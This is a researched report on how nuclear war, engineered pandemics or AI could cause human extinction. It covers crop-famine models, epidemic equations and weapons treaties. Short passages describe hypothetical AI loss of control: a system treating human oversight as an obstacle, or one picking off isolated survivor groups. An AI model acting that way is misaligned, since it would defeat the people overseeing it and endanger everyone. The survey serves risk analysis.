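# Human extinction from nuclear war, engineered pathogens or AI: the evidence and the institutions meant to prevent it

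## What would count as extinction, and which bodies guard against it

Human extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the rest cannot sustain a population. Research on the subject began largely with natural disasters, such as the asteroid impact that coincided with the end of the dinosaurs. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology then added human-made causes. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, according to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

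Arguments about these dangers often conflate three questions: whether the catastrophe could happen, whether it would kill everyone, and whether anybody could detect it and stop it in time. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a nuclear war could start this week, but that does not mean it would end the species.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

An event causes human extinction if it leaves nobody able to keep the species going, and the death toll is a poor guide to that. A disease that made everyone infertile might kill nobody, but the species would still die out within about a century. A war that killed seven billion people would not cause extinction if the survivors could still farm and raise children.

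Existential risk is a wider term than extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) takes the usual definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. If billions died and the survivors lived in villages for thousands of years, never rebuilding what they had lost, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. The definition depends on a view of what future is desirable, and critics doubt that most people alive would share Bostrom's.

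A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, but most of humanity may survive it. There is no agreed threshold. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would leave about three billion alive. Other modellers expect much milder effects on the climate.

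### The survival arithmetic

If 99.99% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today died, about 820,000 would remain. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND who led a study of AI and extinction, makes this calculation in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about six people in every ten million.

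A species' minimum viable population is the smallest that could sustain itself over generations. Estimates differ partly because conservation biologists require different odds of survival. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook and colleagues, 2006) used a 90% chance of lasting 100 years and reported a median of 1,377 individuals across 1,198 species. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) adjusted published figures for 212 species to a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years for humans, and reported a median of 4,169.

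Genetics leads to a similar range. A common rule of thumb is that a population needs an effective size of at least 500 in the long term. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. It is usually a small fraction of the head count, because not everyone breeds and some leave far more offspring than others. On that basis, *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* gives a long-term requirement of 2,500 to 5,000 individuals. A 2010 literature review by Traill, Brook and colleagues, *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, also concluded that a population needs thousands of individuals rather than hundreds.

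None of these figures is for humans. Traill and colleagues found that body weight, fertility and similar traits hardly predicted a species' minimum, so the human minimum can't easily be estimated from them. The closest to a direct estimate comes from research on starship crews. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a closed community over 6,300 years, with random deaths, infertility and a plague-like disaster in the year 2500. A community that started with 98 people survived in every run.

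However, simulated authorities managed that crew strictly, counting its members every year, rationing births and forbidding unions between relatives. When the simulation instead held women to an average of two children regardless of population size, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until around year 1300 of the voyage. The birth rule affected survival more than a hundredfold difference in crew size did. Survivors of a real catastrophe would have no such management, and probably little medicine, so a few thousand seems a more sensible working figure than 98.

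### Why the death toll is a poor guide

The figure of 820,000 doesn't show where the survivors would be. If a disease killed 99.99% of people in every place, a town of ten thousand would have one person left. A city of ten million would have about a thousand, without power, piped water or food deliveries, and many of them might never form a community. If the disease instead killed everyone except 5,000 people on a remote island, far fewer would survive, but they would have their families, boats and fields, and the skills to use them.

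An isolated group of survivors would have nowhere else to go if disaster struck. *World ships* (2020) describes the same problem for vessels that would carry settlers for generations. It reports that the researcher who argued for the largest crews did so partly because he expected a catastrophe to strike eventually, and a single isolated population has no "geographical reserve". Several groups of 5,000 on different continents would be much safer than one.

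Living in varied habitats helps for the same reason. People live in deserts, rainforests, the Arctic and on islands far from any trade route, and a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all of them to cause extinction. Cold that ruins grain in Canada may leave an equatorial fishery usable, and a virus needs a carrier to cross the sea. Vermeer thought some communities would inevitably isolate themselves during a species-ending pandemic, and he treated this as the main obstacle to killing everyone by disease.

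Dispersal protects less well against an opponent that can wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues, against Vermeer's study, that an AI system with lasting control could take its time and eliminate the remaining groups one by one. Whether AI could take such control is itself disputed, but if it did, islands and mountains would lose much of their value as refuges. A viable population might also not remain viable. In a passage of its May 2025 report quoted by the online outlet The Sociable, RAND warned that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

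### The natural background rate

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the long record of human survival to estimate a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. It assumes a constant annual rate of extinction, μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, is about two million years old. At an annual rate of 1 in 870,000, a lineage would have only a one in ten chance of lasting that long. The paper concludes that the true annual risk from natural causes is likely to be below this rate, which is equivalent to roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

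They also set a far more cautious limit, using only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed. They ruled out any extinction rate that would give the species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, which gives a nearly certain ceiling of 1 in 14,000 a year. The lower figure, 1 in 870,000, is based on the survival of the whole genus, which has continued even though *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out. It is therefore optimistic for a single species, though not wildly so, since fossils put the median lifespan of a hominin species at about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record.

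Only survivors can do the calculation, which could make the risk look lower than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that, in the simplest case, correcting for it raised the ceiling by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the few lineages that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it early, so humanity's long past is evidence against a very high risk. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a nearly fixed length of time to appear, which the researchers considered implausible.

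Ó hÉigeartaigh reports another caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who argues that the estimate leaves out how old hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern societies. A severe solar storm would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but today it could disable the electricity networks that billions of people depend on for food and water. A country might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and launch a real one in response. Baum's point is probably a stronger reason to doubt that civilisation would survive than to doubt that the species would, since the people who depend least on electricity networks are the most likely to survive if those networks failed.

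The method cannot estimate the risk from weapons or AI because it needs a long record of exposure to the hazard, and people have lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, a figure for which nobody has data, that year's risk would have been more than four times the 1-in-14,000 ceiling.

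### The three routes

Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Blast, fire and fallout would kill enormous numbers of people, but not everywhere. The proposed cause of worldwide death is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and cools the ground until harvests fail. Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), each one million tonnes, and disagree about how much would rise. Ó hÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity far less able to deal with other threats.

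Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. By one estimate, the epidemics that came to the Americas with European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population, yet indigenous peoples survived. Engineering could produce pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. In a "wildfire" scenario, a fast-spreading disease disrupts food, water, power and policing. In a "stealth" scenario, an infection without early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone notices. Both are scenarios for the collapse of civilisation, which is less severe than extinction.

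An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical values that a computer adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a model, that uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little or no human direction. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

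AI might contribute to a catastrophe as a tool, for instance by raising a person's chance of making a biological weapon, an effect researchers call uplift. Ó hÉigeartaigh links extinction most directly to loss of control over a system that plans better than people do. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the environment with no regard for human survival. Many leading researchers consider this highly unlikely. Unlike soot or a virus, an AI system has no killing mechanism of its own. It would have to obtain one, so assessing the risk from AI partly means assessing pathogens, warheads and chemicals.

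### What each kind of evidence can show

Climate and epidemic models can show how far harm would spread if their assumptions hold, but they cannot give the chance that someone starts a war or releases a virus. The history of near misses and weapons programmes provides some evidence about that chance, though no human record can include a human extinction. Experiments can measure whether AI helps people with particular steps in making a weapon, but completing those steps does not amount to producing a finished weapon. A case of an AI system acting against its instructions shows that the behaviour occurs, but not that it would persist or succeed outside the conditions in which researchers saw it. Arguments and scenarios test whether a path to extinction is coherent. Expert surveys and individual forecasts record what informed people believe, but agreement among them is no substitute for data.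 For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century is his subjective judgement.

### The treaties and the inspectors

Most of the international controls date from the twentieth century, and each covers a class of weapon or material. The years below are when they were signed or approved.

| Instrument | Year | What it bans or limits | Who verifies |
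|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | No standing inspectorate; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1956 | Military use of nuclear material and equipment under the agency's supervision | IAEA |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by all parties except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons; nobody verifies the duty to pursue disarmament |
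| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons; parties must destroy existing stocks | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | All nuclear test explosions; not in force | A preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of sensors |
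| Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources | 2003 | Loose control of dangerous radioactive sources; not legally binding | Nobody; states report voluntarily |
| New START | 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, to 1,550 each for the United States and Russia; its term ended in February 2026 | Each country inspected the other |

Verification here means that an outside party checks whether a state keeps its commitment. The IAEA does this through safeguards, its system of accounting, inspection and monitoring, and the chemical weapons organisation also has inspectors. The ban on biological weapons is equally broad but has no inspectors, although an engineered pathogen may be the more plausible way to kill everyone. Russia and the United States, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, can each keep thousands of warheads without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban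 on acquiring them.

Some governments have begun to assess the dangers as a group. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk (RAND, 2024). RAND's work for that assessment covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The act does not grant any power of inspection. No worldwide treaty limits how capable an AI system a company or state may build, and no international inspectorate has the right to enter AI laboratories.

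## Climate and crop models of nuclear war

In a nuclear winter, most of the dead would be people far from any target, and most of them would starve. Scientists developed the idea in the early 1980s, when there were about 70,000 nuclear weapons, far more than there were military targets, so cities were almost certain to be attacked. Crutzen and Birks suggested in 1982 that such attacks would also set fire to nearby forests, and Turco and colleagues coined the term "nuclear winter" in 1983, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), a study of how high smoke rises.

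Modellers estimate in steps how a nuclear war could lead to famine. They choose how many weapons explode and where, then estimate what burns, how much soot it makes, how high the soot rises and how long it stays there. From this they calculate the cooling, the lost harvests and the number of people without food. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, found that uncertainty accumulates across all these steps. Its committee, which ran no models of its own, judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about the weapons and fires at the start of the sequence and the ecosystems and societies at the end.

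### Weapons, fires and soot

The most often quoted famine figures come from a 2022 study by a team led from Rutgers University. The team simulated the effects of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. In the smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. In the largest, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. The team took the amounts of soot from earlier studies and did not simulate the fires. It offered the wars as illustrations, since many other wars could produce the same amounts of soot.

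The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 in a war between regional powers, and a single detonation. It assumed that a country would fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest to defend against others. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire everything, and many used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. The committee's largest scenario has fewer than half as many explosions as the Rutgers team's largest.

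Targets matter too, because a warhead that hits a missile silo in open farmland burns much less than one that hits a city centre. The committee asked for scenarios with a realistic mix of both kinds of target. It did not estimate soot or deaths for its own scenarios, so its report contains no alternative famine estimate.

The heat flash from a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the buildings it wrecks. The blast can also blow out flames, or bury fuel under rubble that smoulders and may flare up later. If enough fuel burns at once in favourable weather, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in one powerful column. With less fuel, the wind drives a line of flame across the ground. Firestorms lift smoke higher than these wind-driven fires do. Past city fires are a poor guide to which kind of fire would occur,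 because building materials and fire standards have changed, and researchers know less about what would burn in a modern city than in a forest.

The amount of soot is also uncertain. A 1990 estimate, cited in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025), gave a range of 20 to 290 Tg for a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Most later studies of such a war used 150 Tg. Soot, or black carbon, absorbs sunlight strongly, but fires also produce paler organic particles, and the ratio between them affects how high the smoke rises and how much light it blocks.

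### How high the soot rises

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot can last for years in the stratosphere, which is above the weather. Soot can rise that high because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and make it rise. This happened to smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020. The smoke climbed high into the stratosphere, travelled round the world and lasted for months. However, it contained at most 0.02 Tg of soot, a 250th of the amount in the smallest war scenario.

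Scientists mainly dispute how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere. Older climate studies of an India-Pakistan war started with about 5 Tg already there. For *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, also simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. In the same war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The climate effects were much smaller than in earlier work, and significant changes in global surface temperature ended within five years.

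The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 km up, and this time the cooling resembled the older results. The two sides' climate models therefore roughly agree on the effect of a given amount of soot at a given height. The gap between their results comes mainly from how high the soot rises, which depends on the kind of fire. The amount of soot explains little of the gap, since 3.7 Tg is only about a quarter less than 5 Tg. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups, also attributes their disagreement to the soot source and the type of fire.

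Alan Robock of Rutgers and several colleagues argued that the fire simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and stopped too soon, after 40 minutes. The simulated site was meant to represent South Asia, but *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* identifies it as the East Lake country club district of Atlanta.

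The Los Alamos team responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). It ran more simulations over a range of fuel loads and pointed out that its surface wind of 2.4 metres per second was light enough for a firestorm to form. It defended the short simulation, arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early in the fire. It agreed that the cloud heat needed more research. It conceded that its fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani city centres, where concrete buildings dominate.

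The omission of heat released by condensation in clouds is probably the most serious of the four points, though including it could either raise or lower the estimate of how much soot reaches high altitudes. The heat drives a plume higher, but rain from the same cloud washes soot out, and the National Academies committee called that removal by rain a major unknown.

A third team modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), combining a weather model of individual fire plumes with a global climate model. According to ZME Science, a popular science site, fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs would have little or no effect. This difference comes from the density of fuel and spans much of the gap between the Rutgers and Los Alamos results.

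By one outside calculation from the Los Alamos figures, only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, even in a run with much more fuel. If a war between the United States and Russia made 150 Tg of soot and 6% rose that high, about 9 Tg would stay aloft. That amount lies between the Rutgers team's two smallest cases, in which famine kills hundreds of millions of people rather than five billion. This is only an illustration, because Los Alamos simulated 15-kiloton weapons, not thousands of larger ones. Reisner told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, that the climate impact of a nuclear exchange was still unresolved.

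Between February and August 1945, US air raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for a resulting drop in temperature but could not formally detect one, because the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature are too uncertain. Their result does not support the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the climate, but they said it did not invalidate the theory either, since a nuclear war would make far more smoke.

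The National Academies committee recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The United Nations has appointed an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, due to report in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation, describes the panel as part of an effort to update the scientific assessment.

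### Years of cold and darkness

Researchers describe how long soot lasts by its e-folding time, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated an e-folding time of 8.7 years for soot in the stratosphere after a war that produced 5 Tg of it. Earlier models had given 4 to 6.5 years.

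Cheung and colleagues found a shorter soot lifetime using a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for nuclear war before. They injected 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia. In every case, more than two-thirds of it stayed below about 15 km and disappeared within the first year. The rest had an e-folding time of about three and a half years. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg raised the peak amount above 15 km from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, because a thicker cloud heats the air more, which lifts a larger share of the soot. A war that makes half as much soot may therefore do less than half the long-term damage.

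In the same model, a January war that produced 12 Tg of soot unexpectedly made the first northern summer about 0.36°C warmer than normal worldwide, partly because the heated air radiated warmth down to the ground. Years of cooling followed. The study is a preprint, and its model represents the stratosphere coarsely. The model also became unstable with more than about 40 Tg of soot, so it could not be used to test the worst case.

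In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues compared two climate models' simulations of a war that produces 150 Tg of soot. In both, the global average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C. The last ice age was about 5°C colder than recent times. Coupe told Eos that sunlight at the surface would fall by around 75% within the first couple of years, and the magazine reported a drop of about 58% in global rainfall. Over farmland, the Rutgers team found a maximum cooling of 14.8°C, compared with 1.5°C in its 5 Tg case.

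### From harvests to famine

The Rutgers team fed the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A second model estimated the world's catch of wild sea fish. With 5 Tg of soot, calories from the four crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would exceed any drop since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg they fell by up to 50%, and with 150 Tg by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The fish catch fell less than crop production because the oceans hold their heat, but fish supply far too few calories to replace the lost crops.

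How many people starve depends on what the survivors do with the remaining food. The team assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. It modeled three responses. In the first, farmers keep their animals as before. In the second, farmers keep no animals after the first year, and people eat half of the crops grown for feed. In the third, people eat half of the feed crops and animals get the other half.

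The headline death tolls use the third response, which gives the fewest deaths of the three. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives everyone else nothing. The last column below is the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion, minus both kinds of death.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Killed directly (millions) | Without food at the end of year 2 (millions) | Minimum left alive (billions) |
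|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 | 5.7 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 | 5.2 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 | 4.5 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 | 1.0 |

In the worst case, about 1.36 billion people still have food. The count of people without food assumes that nobody died in the attacks, so some people are counted both as killed in the attacks and as starved. The number of survivors is therefore between about 1.0 and 1.36 billion. If households stopped wasting food, another 260 million people could eat. The calculation uses the food supply and population of 2010, and about 80% of that population has no food. Subtracting five billion deaths from today's population, which leaves about three billion people, therefore overstates the number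 of survivors.

The estimate of more than two billion deaths from an India-Pakistan war applies only to the two largest versions of that war, with 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons, and depends heavily on the assumption that trade stops. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and fed no crops to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. Such cooperation is unlikely, but the result implies that hoarding, as well as cold, would cause much of the famine. With 150 Tg, there would not be enough food for everyone even if it were shared equally.

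The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and damage from ultraviolet light, and the team did not count shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would cut food production further. The estimates also leave out adaptation by farmers, who might limit the losses by switching to hardier varieties or moving their fields to warmer regions. The team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single run for each case above 5 Tg. Most crop models were built for today's climate or a warmer one, so nobody knows how well they predict the effects of a sudden freeze.

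### Ultraviolet light and fallout

Soot that heats the stratosphere also destroys ozone, which blocks most harmful ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed earlier simulations of wars producing 5 and 150 Tg of soot. In the 5 Tg war, global ozone fell by about 25% in one simulation and about 40% in a newer one that added chlorine and bromine from burning cities.

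Ozone loss peaked at about 75% in the 150 Tg war. The smoke blocked ultraviolet light at first, but as it cleared, the ultraviolet index rose above 35 in the tropics. The World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme.

Skin cancer would still kill far fewer people than the famine. Xu and colleagues estimated up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after the 5 Tg war, but up to 17,000 fewer than normal after the 150 Tg war, because smoke would at first block sunlight. They assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before, and did not account for deaths from the war and the famine. They also did not calculate the effect on crops and other plants, which could matter far more for survival.

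Fallout would be deadliest near the targets. An explosion at or near the ground throws up radioactive debris. Some of it falls nearby within 24 hours and is intensely radioactive, while finer particles spread worldwide and last longer. By a standard rule of thumb, radiation from fresh fallout drops to a hundredth of its level at one hour after about two days, and to a thousandth after two weeks. People who can shelter for that long would avoid most of the dose. Congress did not ask the National Academies to study fallout, and the Rutgers harvest figures leave out contamination, so neither study gives a combined toll for fallout and climate effects.

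### Would anyone survive?

None of the six scenarios comes near extinction. If a few thousand people are enough to continue the species, the worst case leaves about 200,000 times as many as needed. But the calculation stops at the end of the second year, and harvests in the 150 Tg scenario are lowest in the third and fourth, so more people would probably starve later. The oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke clears, and the National Academies committee raised the possibility that spreading ice would reflect sunlight and prolong the cold. The committee also noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so twice the soot would not necessarily make it twice as dark.

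The remaining food would be spread very unevenly. In the 150 Tg case, available calories fell by about 99% or more in the United States, Russia and China, but by about 65% in India, which is not a target in that scenario. Australia had enough food for its whole population. Without trade, wheat supplies almost half of Australia's calories, and the model's spring wheat yields there fell little or even rose in the cold. New Zealand also did better than most countries. The Rutgers team expected both countries to receive many refugees.

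Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, studied 38 island nations as possible refuges from a loss of sunlight. They considered energy supply, manufacturing and social stability as well as food, and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most promising. They warned that New Zealand relies on imports such as fuel. Tractors, milk tankers and fishing boats run on diesel, so a country short of fuel might be unable to deliver food even if it grew enough.

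People could also eat foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, insects, protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen, and sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills. The Rutgers team left these out and thought they would be difficult to produce in time for the second year. That delay could kill billions of people, but a community of a few thousand would need much less food and could rely partly on the sea, where the growth of plankton and other plants fell by 37% in the worst case, much less than crops did.

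The largest omission is social collapse. The food calculation assumes that each government distributes its food with perfect efficiency, even though the war may have just destroyed its roads, ports and power stations. A real government might lack the fuel, authority or will to feed everyone. The National Academies committee listed mass displacement, hoarding, disease and failures that spread from one system to another, and found such outcomes difficult to predict because it is hard to know how people would behave. Collapse could easily kill most of the billion people who survive in the food model.

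Collapse would cause extinction only if it killed almost everyone in Australia, in India and on remote Pacific islands, and deaths continued until no viable group remained. Many villages that grow or catch their own food are in the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere, far from the likely targets. The cold in the published scenarios does not make those places uninhabitable, so extinction would require another cause, such as an epidemic among the survivors or a second war.

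## Epidemic models and the biology of a species-ending pathogen

A disease can reach people whom a nuclear war would spare, because travellers carry it to places that nobody attacked. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the 1918 influenza spread to virtually every human community and killed more than 50 million people, at most about 5% of the world's population. Smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century, but the population more than doubled over those decades.

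The Americas lost an estimated 90% of their indigenous population after Europeans arrived, because colonists brought several diseases to people with no immunity to any of them. War, enslavement, displacement and hunger added to the deaths. Some peoples lost even more, such as the Western Abenaki, 98% of whom died. If a pandemic killed 98% of everyone alive today, about 164 million people would survive.

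Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Disease has wiped out mainly amphibians, plus one mammal, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island. A widespread species can survive even a very lethal disease. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease is highly contagious and kills 80–100% of infected adults (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, 2023). But young rabbits can carry it without symptoms, and rabbits are still common.

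No known disease both infects nearly everyone and kills nearly everyone it infects. Untreated rabies kills almost every patient, but people hardly ever pass it on. Chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population but kills very few of them. The two traits tend not to evolve together, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. This trade-off is weaker for a disease that kills people long after they have infected others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think a pathogen with the worst of every trait is unlikely to arise naturally, but that someone might be able to combine those traits using biotechnology.

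### How many people an epidemic misses

Epidemiologists use a simple equation for the share of a population that an unchecked epidemic eventually infects:

z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

Here z is the fraction of people infected by the end of the epidemic. R₀, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The term exp(−R₀z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −R₀z. Because z appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to put a guess for z into the right-hand side, calculate a new z, and repeat with that value until it stops changing.

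The equation comes from a person's chance of escaping infection. In a population of N people, zN eventually catch the disease, and each of them has R₀ contacts close enough to pass it on. If those contacts fall on people at random, each person receives R₀z of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−R₀z). The people who receive none never catch the disease, and they make up 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z = exp(−R₀z).

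With R₀ = 3, the epidemic infects about 94% of people, and about 490 million of the 8.2 billion now alive escape infection. With R₀ = 10, about 370,000 escape. Some people escape because, late in an epidemic, most of the people an infected person meets have already had the disease. The last column below adds the infected people who would survive if the disease killed 99% of those it infected.

| R₀ | Share infected | People never infected | Total survivors if 99% of the infected die |
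|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 (early SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus) | 92.4% | 620 million | 700 million |
| 3 | 94.0% | 490 million | 570 million |
| 6 (upper estimate for smallpox) | 99.75% | 21 million | 100 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 370,000 | 82 million |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 6,800 | 82 million |

An R₀ of about 14 would reduce the number of people who escape infection to close to the few thousand that might continue the species. Textbooks commonly give measles an R₀ of 12 to 18, so such a value is not biologically absurd. At that level, the number of survivors would depend mainly on the disease's lethality. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 820,000 alive.

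### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that anyone can meet anyone else. In practice, people mostly meet their neighbours, so a local outbreak can end before anyone carries the infection to the next valley or island. Isolation therefore leaves more people uninfected than the equation predicts.

It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If a disease killed most of the people it infected, people would stay at home, close roads and turn back ships, and each infected person would infect fewer others. As Gopal and colleagues point out, China suppressed widespread transmission of COVID-19 for nearly three years with lockdowns and mandatory testing, then failed against the more contagious Omicron variant. A country that held out for three years might outlast a disease that kills within weeks, because the epidemic elsewhere would run out of hosts. Three years would not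 be enough if carriers stayed healthy for longer, or if the disease also lived in animals.

Some people would probably survive infection because of their genes. If one person in a million had this genetic resistance, about 8,200 people worldwide would have it, but only ten in a city of ten million. Relatives often share genetic variants, so the survivors might be less scattered than this average suggests.

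The hardest obstacle to a disease killing everyone is probably the communities that cut themselves off, because a disease that reached most of them could still easily miss some. Suppose there were 1,000 such communities and the disease had an independent 99% chance of reaching each. The chance of its reaching all of them would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the chance for each were 99.9%, the chance of reaching all of them would be 37%. These numbers are invented, and real chances would not be independent, since one supply ship might visit many islands.

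The equation can also underestimate the number infected, because it describes a single epidemic that ends. If the disease never disappeared, people who escaped the first wave would face it again every year, and so would their children.

### Scenarios meant to overcome these limits

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team at RAND concluded someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. If three diseases infected everyone, and each killed 99% regardless of the others, about 8,200 people would survive. If each disease instead missed 5% of people at random and killed 99% of the rest, about 1.7 million would survive.

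In practice many of the same people would escape every disease, because an island that turned ships away would keep out all the infections they carried. Adding pathogens therefore raises lethality much more than it raises the number of people exposed, and Vermeer's objection about communities that isolate themselves still applies. Gopal and colleagues worry more about speed. Several agents released in many places at once would spread faster than an outbreak from one city, and doctors would need a separate defence against each agent.

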